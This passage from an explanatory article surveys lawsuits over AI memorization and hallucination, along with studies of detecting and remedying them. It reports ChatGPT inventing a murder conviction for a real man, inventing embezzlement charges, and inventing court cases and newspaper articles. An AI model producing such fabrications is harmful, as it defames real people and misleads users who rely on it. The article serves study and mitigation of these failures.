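The judgment isn't final. HLC's *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)* lists the case as pending at Munich's Higher Regional Court. In July 2026 the regional court ruled against the music generator Suno in another case brought by GEMA. The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026) reports that the court again compared the model to JPEG and MP3 files and found that memorizing the songs infringed copyright.

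### Watermarks in London

A week before the GEMA ruling, an English judge decided that a model was not a copy of its training data. Getty Images, which licenses photographs, had sued Stability AI, the developer of the image generator Stable Diffusion. Harbottle & Lewis' *Model Behaviour* explains that Getty dropped its claim about the training process for lack of evidence. Getty also dropped its copyright claim about the generated images. The main remaining copyright question was whether Stability had imported an "infringing copy" into the UK by making the model available there.

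In the High Court's *Getty Images -v- Stability AI* (2025), Mrs Justice Joanna Smith decided that Stability's model had not stored copies of Getty's photographs. According to *Getty Images v Stability AI*, by the barrister Laura Adde (2026), the evidence showed that the model's weights had never contained or stored such copies. The law firm Paul Weiss notes that the judge accepted that there was evidence of training on Getty's works. The judge later gave Getty permission to appeal on the meaning of "infringing copy".

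The London and Munich rulings conflict less than they appear to. Neither court treated a model as a copy of a work merely because it was trained on that work. The Munich court relied on outputs in which the lyrics were recognizable, while Getty had dropped its copyright claim over outputs by the end of the London trial. But the courts also applied different tests. The Munich court asked whether someone could use the model to make the work perceptible again, and the London judge asked whether the model contained a copy. A photograph that Stable Diffusion could reliably recreate would probably pass the Munich test but might not pass the London one.

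Getty won a small part of its trade mark claim. Stable Diffusion had sometimes added a watermark, often garbled, from Getty or its subsidiary iStock to images it generated. Law360's *Getty Gets Pyrrhic Victory In UK Stability AI Case* (2025) reports that the judge found watermarks identical to iStock's, but only one infringing example of Getty's own. Mishcon de Reya's *Getty Images v Stability AI* (2025) describes the infringement as limited and historical, because it concerned only certain versions of the model.

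Like the subtitle credits that Whisper produces for silent audio, these watermarks are probably misplaced recall, since the same mark appears on a huge number of unrelated photographs. The rest of the picture can still be new, so copyright in Getty's photographs may not cover it. Trade mark law can, because the watermark suggests that the picture came from Getty. A garbled watermark weakens the trade mark claim, since the owner usually has to show that the mark is identical or confusingly similar to its own.

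### The New York Times against OpenAI and Microsoft

The New York Times's December 2023 complaint accused OpenAI and Microsoft of both copying and false attribution. It included long passages from Times articles that ChatGPT had reproduced almost word for word. It also included citations to articles the Times had never published. When asked for an essay on how newspapers had linked orange juice to a type of cancer, a GPT model cited a nonexistent Times article, giving a headline and a date in January 2020.

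OpenAI called regurgitation a "rare bug" in a blog post reported by Fortune (2024). In its motion to dismiss, OpenAI described regurgitation and hallucination as "two fringe behaviors". It also accused the Times of manipulating prompts to force the copying. According to IPWatchdog's *New York Judge Keeps Key Aspects of Suit Against OpenAI Alive* (2025), the Times had given ChatGPT the first few words or sentences of its articles. Extraction studies use the same method to test for memorization, but this method can't show how often ordinary users receive a copied article.

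In April 2025 the US District Court for the Southern District of New York (2025) let the main copyright claims proceed. It also refused to dismiss claims by the Daily News and other newspapers that the companies had diluted their trade marks, finding it plausible that the marks were famous. In December it let part of a similar claim by the publisher Ziff Davis proceed. When deciding whether to dismiss a claim, a judge assumes that the alleged facts are true, so these rulings don't establish that a false attribution harmed anyone.

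Much more evidence became public in September 2026, when both sides asked the judge to decide major questions without a trial. The table shows figures from OpenAI's *Defendants’ Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026), which also reports the results of the publishers' experts.

| Test | Size | Result |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's search of real conversations | 20 million conversations | 24 verbatim reproductions |
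| OpenAI's prompts about randomly chosen articles | 710 articles, over 68,000 outputs | None |
| OpenAI's attempts to force copying | 19 articles, over 9,400 prompts | 2.3% of the text on average |
| The publishers' attempts to force copying | Over 250 million prompts | Parts of under 2.6% of works; on average under 4.4% of each |

The publishers' experts found similar or lower rates of copying in real conversations, so the two sides largely agree that it is rare. OpenAI's result is about one case in 830,000 conversations, or about 1,200 in a billion. But most people don't ask a chatbot about old newspaper articles, so this rate doesn't measure how much of the articles the model has memorized. The attempts to force copying are better evidence of that, but they too give only a minimum.

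OpenAI has also used a filter to block regurgitation, and a filter can hide memorized text without removing it from the model. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that a judge ordered the company to produce 88 million output logs that predate the filter. According to PPC Land, a marketing news site, the experts' opening reports identified 68 alleged regurgitations in 108 million conversations. If those conversations include the earlier logs, as seems likely from the totals, copying was apparently rare without the filter too.

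OpenAI's expert concluded that a user would easily have recognized the source in 63 of those 68 cases. In the other five, someone could presumably have mistaken a newspaper's words for the chatbot's own. OpenAI used the expert's conclusion to rebut a claim that it had removed copyright notices from articles, so the conclusion comes from an interested party.

The publishers, who claim rights in more than 10.8 million works, mainly argue that OpenAI infringed copyright by copying articles to train its models, regardless of how much of them ChatGPT later reproduced. OpenAI replies that training is fair use, an exception in American copyright law, because it turns the articles into something new and nobody owns the facts in them. Low rates of copying in ChatGPT's outputs support OpenAI's argument that ChatGPT doesn't replace the articles, but are less relevant to the objection that OpenAI copied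 whole articles without paying.

Rijo (2026) reports in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* that the parties were still waiting for a ruling on 2 November 2026. OpenAI's and the publishers' motions concern copying and copyright notices, so a ruling on them would not decide whether invented articles damaged the newspapers' reputations.

### Real people and invented crimes

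In March 2025 the privacy organization noyb filed a complaint with Norway's data protection authority on behalf of Arve Hjalmar Holmen. He had asked ChatGPT who he was, and it replied that he had murdered two of his sons, tried to kill the third and received a 21-year prison sentence. The crime was invented, but ChatGPT correctly gave his home town and the number and sex of his children. The model could have guessed that he had three sons, since many families do, but the home town is harder to explain as a guess.

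The true details made the accusation more believable and left little doubt about who was being accused. European data protection law requires personal data to be accurate, and noyb argued that a general warning about mistakes doesn't meet that requirement. Admitting that the story was a hallucination supports the complaint, because it means the data was inaccurate.

In May 2025, a court in the US state of Georgia decided a defamation case that the radio host Mark Walters had brought against OpenAI. The journalist Fred Riehl had asked ChatGPT about a lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun rights group. ChatGPT said that the group's founder was accusing Walters of embezzling the group's money. The foundation, its founder, Walters and the lawsuit were all real, but the lawsuit had nothing to do with Walters or embezzlement.

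OpenAI won without a trial. The court held that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position wouldn't have taken the output as fact, since ChatGPT had warned him about its limits and he soon established that the story was false. OpenAI's warnings about hallucination therefore helped its defence. The court also found that Walters had not shown that OpenAI was at fault, and that he could not recover damages. The facts were unusually favourable to the company, because Riehl didn't believe the story and never published it. Someone who lost a job because an employer believed a chatbot's false accusation would have a stronger case.

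### Invented cases in legal filings

Lawyers have also submitted hallucinations to courts as legal authority. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a New York injury case, two lawyers relied on six nonexistent decisions generated by ChatGPT. The judge fined them and their firm $5,000 in June 2023. One decision supposedly came from a federal appeals court, whose clerk confirmed that the court had no such case and that the docket number belonged to a different one. Courts keep records of their decisions, so they can usually prove that a case doesn't exist, much as the Guardian could with its missing articles. The docket number could be a recombination or a coincidence. The judge didn't need to know which, because lawyers are responsible for checking their citations.

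### What limits the record

Researchers can use the court records to answer some questions they would otherwise have to leave open. OpenAI conceded that it had trained on the nine songs. Getty's lawyers obtained internal messages in which Stability's staff discussed how common the watermarks were. Simmons & Simmons' *Getty Images v Stability AI* reports that there were 19 witnesses and two experts at the trial.

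Each side in a lawsuit selects the outputs that help its case. The New York Times attached examples of copying to its complaint as Exhibit J, and Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Seeks NYT’s Prompts, Consultant Deposition in AI Lawsuit* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked the court for the prompts and outputs used to make it. A long exact match is evidence of memorization even if it took a thousand attempts to produce, but a court would also need the failed attempts to calculate how often such matches occur.

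A party may also withhold evidence. In July 2026 the Times and other publishers asked the court to penalize OpenAI for allegedly doing so, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *New York Times and other publishers ask court to penalize OpenAI* (2026). The publishers have postponed their request for a ruling on OpenAI's outputs until the court decides that dispute. OpenAI says in *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit* that lawyers on the publishers' side cited a study without disclosing that they had funded it, and later withdrew it.

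PPC Land notes that in September 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a case brought by authors. A settlement ends a lawsuit without a trial at which both sides' experts would testify, so its size is weak evidence of how much a model memorized.

We can't combine the results of different cases into one rate, because the courts and parties count different things. To prove that OpenAI had copied their articles for training, the Times and the Daily News group rely on works for which at least 80 percent of the three-word sequences match, along with one sequence of 16 words. The Munich court looked for recognizable creative elements in what the chatbot wrote. By its test, the 25-word chorus of "36 Grad" infringed copyright despite the invented verse that followed, but an extraction study with a 37-word minimum wouldn't count it.

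## Which remedies fit which cause

A remedy for one kind of bad output can be useless against another. Teaching a model to admit ignorance helps when it would otherwise guess, but not when it has learned a false date from a website or recites a copyrighted novel. Even Whisper's false transcripts needed two remedies, one to stop it from outputting text when it should output none and another for the stock phrases.

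### Measuring how much the answers vary

An invented answer often changes when the model answers again, because nothing in its training strongly favours one wrong answer over another. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, turned this into a score. Their software samples several answers to the same question and groups those that mean the same thing. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, so "1851" and "It opened in 1851" form one group. The score measures how widely the answers spread across the groups:

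semantic entropy = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + …)

Each *p* is the share of answers in one group. The standard version also uses the model's token probabilities, but simple counting works about as well and needs only the answers.

Suppose someone asks a chatbot ten times each when three bridges opened:

| What the model learned in training | Its ten answers | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|
| The correct year, 1874 | 1874 every time | 0 |
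| Nothing about the bridge | 1851 four times, 1862 three times, 1839 twice, 1870 once | 1.28 |
| A website's misprint, 1847 | 1847 every time | 0 |

For the second bridge, the sum is 0.4 × 0.92 + 0.3 × 1.20 + 0.2 × 1.61 + 0.1 × 2.30, or 1.28. Ten different answers would give 2.30. A system that declines to answer when the score is above, say, 1 would avoid guessing about the second bridge but would still give the wrong year for the third, because the learned falsehood gets the same score as the truth.

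Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on 30 combinations of models and question sets. On average, it rated a random correct answer as more reliable than a random wrong one 79 percent of the time, compared with 69 percent for a version that measured uncertainty about the exact wording instead of the meaning. Semantic entropy can raise false alarms. When a model gave the launch date of a television service sometimes as "1998" and sometimes as "1 October 1998", the software treated these as different answers and flagged the question.

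### Errors that repeat every time

Farquhar and colleagues state that their method, semantic entropy, isn't suited to consistent errors learned from training data. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested it on errors that repeat. They took questions that a model had answered wrongly, sampled 15 more answers to each, and separated the errors that came back every time from those that varied. Across four models and two question sets, semantic entropy rated correct answers as more reliable than varying errors 82 to 92 percent of the time. For repeated errors the figure was 36 to 54 percent, which is about chance. It can fall below 50 percent because a repeated error always has the lowest possible entropy, while correct answers sometimes vary.

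This result partly follows from the test's design, since Tan and colleagues chose the repeated errors for their consistency. But other detectors also did worse on them, including one that uses the model's internal activity. Larger models made fewer varying errors but about as many repeated ones, or slightly more. If that trend continues, resampling will catch a shrinking share of errors.

Tan and colleagues suggest common misconceptions in the training data as one cause of repeated errors, but they didn't test this. One of their findings suggests that widely shared misconceptions aren't the main cause. Llama 3.1 70B repeated the same error on only 9.6 percent of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B had repeated one. The larger model may have known more of the answers, but two models that had learned the same popular myths should make the same errors more often.

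Because repeated errors differ between models, a second model can help find them. Tan and colleagues had another model read each answer and used its internal activity as additional evidence for their error detector, whose success rate on repeated errors rose from 75–86 percent to 81–93 percent. A second model helps less if both models learned the same falsehood, as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 apparently did with "vegetative electron microscopy".

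### Letting the model decline

The simplest way to get a model to abstain is to tell it that it may. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, asked two small models factual questions in many wordings and under several sampling settings. Of the questions that a model got wrong at first, 36 percent drew a confident wrong answer under every condition. When the researchers added a prompt telling the model to say "I don't know" if uncertain, the share fell to 4 percent.

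That result overstates the improvement, because a question left the group if the model declined even once, under any of the conditions. The model may still have answered it wrongly and confidently most of the time. The result shows that models can often recognize that they don't know something, but not how often they would admit it in normal use.

For another 62 percent of the wrongly answered questions, at least one rewording or change of settings produced the right answer. The model had presumably stored many of these facts, so a better prompt might be enough to retrieve them. But for the median question, only 13 to 17 percent of the rewordings worked, and some of those successes may have been lucky guesses.

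The most troublesome questions are the 4 percent that a model always answered wrongly and never declined. Seven detectors based on uncertainty missed half of these errors. Falsehoods learned from training data would produce this pattern, but Kim and colleagues didn't search any training data to check whether they were the cause. They call these errors "confabulations", while Farquhar and colleagues use the word for answers that vary at random. Anyone comparing detectors needs to check which meaning a paper uses.

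Abstention also costs some correct answers, and developers have little incentive to train for it while most tests reward guessing, as OpenAI argues.

### Removing learned falsehoods

If a model repeats an error because the error was in its training data, the most direct remedy is to remove or correct that text before training. Ai2 did this when it deleted the examples that had apparently taught its model a false cutoff date. Filtering may also reduce errors that the model invents. *Learning Rules, Memorizing Facts* (2026) cites work by Ye and colleagues in which removing some of the training data helped models make better use of their limited memory for facts.

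Filtering a falsehood out of training data is difficult because developers have to find every text that supports it. When Sindlinger and colleagues deleted sentences that stated certain facts, the retrained model still got about 60 percent of those facts right. A widely repeated falsehood could survive in the same way, though an obscure one should be easier to remove. Filters also have to recognize what is false, which is hard with texts like the journal article that cited the bixonimania hoax.

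Filtering web text can't remove falsehoods that a model writes itself and then learns during reinforcement learning. *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training* tests a common safeguard, a penalty for drifting too far from the model's starting point. The penalty lowered the average memorization score by only about half a point, from 5.7. Memorization was strongest for questions that the model rarely answered correctly, probably because the training method rewards rare successes more. Rewarding accurate reasoning as well as correct answers might work better. But checking every sentence is expensive, and punishing false statements that the model later retracts could discourage it from considering alternatives.

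After training, developers can try to change the model itself. Editing adjusts selected weights so that the model gives a new answer to a particular question, while unlearning trains it to stop producing chosen text. Both require knowing what to target. *ParaPO* (Chen, Brahman and colleagues, 2025) applied unlearning to a set of books, and Llama 3.1 8B stopped reproducing passages from them but still reproduced most of the web text that it had before. This experiment tested copying rather than false beliefs, so it is weak evidence about how well unlearning would remove a falsehood.

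*Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2024) found no specific weights that held a memorized passage and concluded that removing such text without making the model worse would be very difficult. Correcting falsehoods through ordinary fine-tuning also has side effects. In a test in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, fine-tuning made a model less accurate about facts it already knew.

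### Looking the answer up

Retrieval does not change the model's weights. The system searches for relevant documents and adds them to the prompt, and the model answers from them. *Revisiting Hallucination Detection with Effective Rank-based Uncertainty* (2025) recommends retrieval and editing for errors that come from wrong knowledge, because a model is usually confident about those errors.

In tests by Kim and colleagues, methods that supplied outside knowledge corrected about 20 percent of the persistent errors they flagged, while methods without it corrected almost none. Twenty percent is low for a remedy that should provide what the model lacks, and the researchers suspect that the added text often didn't contain the missing fact.

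Retrieval can also introduce a falsehood that the model never learned, as it almost certainly did with bixonimania in April 2024. Restricting searches to reputable sources helps, but a medical journal published the article that cited the hoax, and Google Scholar lists papers that don't exist. A careful system would look for several sources and check that they didn't all copy from the same page.

### Training a model to quote

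Memorization is useful when someone wants the exact words of a poem or a trustworthy sentence that is easy to check. Zhang, Marone and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable by Design*, trained models to quote Wikipedia from memory. They sampled several answers to each question, scored each answer by the share of its 25-character strings that also occur in Wikipedia, and trained the models to prefer the answers that quoted more.

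For Llama 2 7B, the average score rose from 34.9 to 54.5 percent. When asked who had won the most NBA Most Valuable Player awards, the original model named LeBron James "with 4 championships", although its answer also credited Bill Russell with five of the awards. The retrained model correctly named Kareem Abdul-Jabbar, with six. On TruthfulQA, the share of answers that were both true and informative rose from 46.6 to 51.5 percent, while scores on four tests of general ability fell by less than two points.

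A high quotation score doesn't guarantee an accurate quotation. A 200-character sentence contains 176 overlapping 25-character strings. If the model copies it perfectly except for writing 1847 instead of 1874, the two wrong digits affect 26 of those strings, and the sentence still scores about 85 percent. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the score doesn't distinguish many short quotations from a few long ones, so a model could score well by combining familiar phrases into a false statement. They also warn that the same training could make a model reveal private or copyrighted text if developers chose the wrong collection to quote from.

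### Preventing unwanted copying

Developers can reduce copying before, during or after training. Before training, they can delete duplicates. This should help, because *Positional Fragility in LLMs* (2025) found that models could reproduce more of a passage from a public-domain book the more often it appeared in their training data. But removing exact duplicates leaves near-copies, and Liu and colleagues found that models can rebuild a text from those.

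Goldfish loss trains a model to predict only some of the tokens in each text. The model still reads every token, but training skips the same predictions each time a passage recurs. When the model later generates the passage, it has to guess the skipped tokens. If a 500-token passage has ten skipped tokens and the model guesses each one correctly with a probability of 0.6, it will reproduce the whole passage exactly only about once in 165 attempts.

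*Positional Fragility in LLMs* reports that an 8-billion-weight model trained normally reproduced most test passages almost perfectly after training on them 128 times, with overlap scores above 0.95 out of 1. With Goldfish loss, which skipped 2 percent of tokens, the scores stayed below 0.4. *Democratizing AI* (2025) used a much stronger setting on models with 70 and 405 billion weights and reduced exact copying to about the level for text the models hadn't seen in the experiment. The largest model still copied slightly more as training went on, probably because it had memorized some of the skipped tokens in earlier training.

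After training, software can compare each output with a list of protected texts and block matches above a minimum length. A filter that blocks only exact matches of 50 tokens or more will miss the infringing 25-word chorus from the Munich case, as well as copies with small errors. Ippolito and colleagues warned in the title of a 2023 paper, cited in *Output Vector Editing for Memorization Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2026), that preventing verbatim output gives "a false sense of privacy". A filter for exact wording won't stop a model from giving someone's address in a new sentence.

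### Do these remedies make models less accurate?

Preventing a model from copying text word for word need not stop it from learning facts. *FictionalQA* (2025) reports that models very often learn a fact from a document without memorizing its wording. The models trained with Goldfish loss did about as well as the others, or better, on general benchmarks, but these mostly test well-known facts. Rare facts are at greater risk because a model may have only one chance to learn a date, and Goldfish loss might mask it.

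For exact quotations, however, the best evidence comes from ParaPO, a method Chen and colleagues developed. They found 16,000 passages that a model could complete almost exactly, had another model paraphrase them, and trained the first model to prefer the paraphrases. They then tested whether the trained model could continue passages from the web and books, and whether it could recite the openings of public-domain books and poems on request.

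| Version of Llama 3.1 8B | Web passages reproduced | Book passages reproduced | Requested texts recited | General knowledge score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 33.4% | 15.6% | 26.5% | 64.0% |
| After unlearning the books | 28.3% | 0.0% | 17.0% | 64.0% |
| After ParaPO | 21.6% | 1.6% | 1.5% | 61.2% |

ParaPO nearly eliminated copying from books, but it did the same to the ability to quote on request. The knowledge score fell by 2.8 points, which suggests some loss of accuracy, though it fell by only 1.1 points for a Qwen model.

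A model that has learned to prefer paraphrases might well give one when someone asks for the exact text, and so misquote a passage it could otherwise have quoted correctly. Chen and colleagues don't report how often this happened, and their test couldn't have shown it reliably. The test counts a recitation as successful if a little over half of the words match in the right order, so a recitation with many wrong words could pass, and a refusal and a confident misquotation would both count as failures. None of the studies of duplicate removal, Goldfish loss or ParaPO described here measured whether its remedy increased misquotation.

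Chen and colleagues largely solved the problem of lost quotations by training a model to follow an instruction that permits or forbids copying. With copying permitted, the chatbot Tulu 3 8B recited 27.5 percent of the requested texts, almost as many as before. With copying forbidden, it reproduced 7.6 percent of the web passages instead of 19.9 percent, but it also did worse on a test of following instructions. The memorized text is evidently still in the model, so forbidding copying may be enough for a user who wants original writing, but perhaps not for a court that regards the model itself as a copy.

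### One detector for two problems

*Learning on LLM Output Signatures for Gray-Box Behavior Analysis* (Bar-Shalom, Frasca and colleagues, 2025) uses one design to detect both hallucination and contamination. The detector, LOS-Net, is a small neural network that examines the probabilities a model gives to the 1,000 most likely tokens at each position, along with the probability and rank of the token that actually appears. The other tokens' probabilities matter because a token with a probability of 0.5 may have one equally likely alternative or dozens of unlikely ones.

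LOS-Net uses the probabilities for the model's own answer to detect hallucinations, and the probabilities for a text that may have been in the training data to detect contamination. The table shows how often LOS-Net ranked a random pair in the right order. Guessing would be right 50 percent of the time.

| Task | Models tested | Correct order |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in answers to general-knowledge questions | Mistral 7B, Llama 3 8B | 73% |
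| Errors in naming an actor's role in a film | Mistral 7B, Llama 3 8B | 72–77% |
| Errors in judging whether a film review is positive | Mistral 7B, Llama 3 8B | 91–95% |
| Books in the training data | Two Pythia and two Llama models | 89–96% |

LOS-Net's best results for hallucination come from a task where the language model judges film reviews, so its errors are wrong judgements rather than invented facts. In the book tests, the books in the language model's training data were older and often famous, while the others appeared after 2023, so LOS-Net may have learned to recognize recent or unfamiliar writing rather than memorization. The tests did use books that LOS-Net hadn't seen in its own training.

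LOS-Net's contamination detector, trained on one language model, generally worked on others without further training. Its hallucination detector needed brief retraining before it beat simple probability scores on other models. Because the two detectors were trained separately, LOS-Net can't determine whether a particular false statement is a learned falsehood or an invention. That would require training it on hallucinations of known origin, such as planted ones.

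### From a suspicious output to a remedy

Since no single test identifies the cause, an investigator has to combine several:

1. Check the output against reliable sources, part by part. It may be true, or only partly false.
2. Ask again about ten times in new conversations, then reword the question. Varying answers suggest invention, while repeated ones fit both memorization and a strong preference.
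3. Search the model's training data, or a similar public collection, for the whole statement and then for its parts.
4. Run the same test on similar material that the model can't have seen, to find out how often a match would occur anyway.
5. Choose a remedy for the most likely cause, then repeat the first two steps to see whether it worked.

In one example from *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models*, GPT-4.1 gave a false reference to "Generative Adversarial Nets: A Review and New Perspectives", by Ian Goodfellow and others, in *Communications of the ACM*, 2023, volume 66, issue 2, pages 84–96. A search finds a real article by the same authors in the same journal, but it is called "Generative adversarial networks" and appeared in 2020, in volume 63, issue 11, pages 139–144. The two records have a similarity score of 0.914 out of 1, so software that accepts close matches would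 probably accept the false one.

The wrong volume matches the wrong year, since the journal publishes one volume a year and volume 66 is the one for 2023. GPT-4.1 may have started from that year, which was also in the prompt's sample record, and chosen the volume to match. An investigator should therefore repeat the request without the sample. If the authors stay the same while the year and pages change, the model probably recalled the authors and guessed the rest. If the model gives the same false reference every time, it might be a learned falsehood.

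The next step is to search for the complete false title. A web page that contained it before GPT-4.1's training data ended would be evidence that the model learned it. A later page might have copied the title from a chatbot. If the search finds only the separate parts, the model more likely recombined them, especially since the false subtitle belongs to a real survey that Yoshua Bengio co-wrote.

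For the matched comparison, the investigator could give GPT-4.1 the title of the real article and ask for its page numbers, then do the same for 99 articles that the journal published after the model's training data ended. If the model got only the first article's pages right, the p-value would be 0.01, which is good evidence that it had memorized them. The error would then be more likely to come from the prompt than from a gap in the model's knowledge.

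Whatever the outcome, the best remedy for users is to have software look up the article in the journal's records and copy the details. Filtering the training data would make sense only if it contained the false title, and nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether it did. An investigator can show that GPT-4.1 has information about the real article and that the false title is missing from every public collection, but the title might still have been in a private source. Even if the title turned up on a public page, only OpenAI could check whether the model had trained on that page, and only retraining without it would show whether it caused the error.
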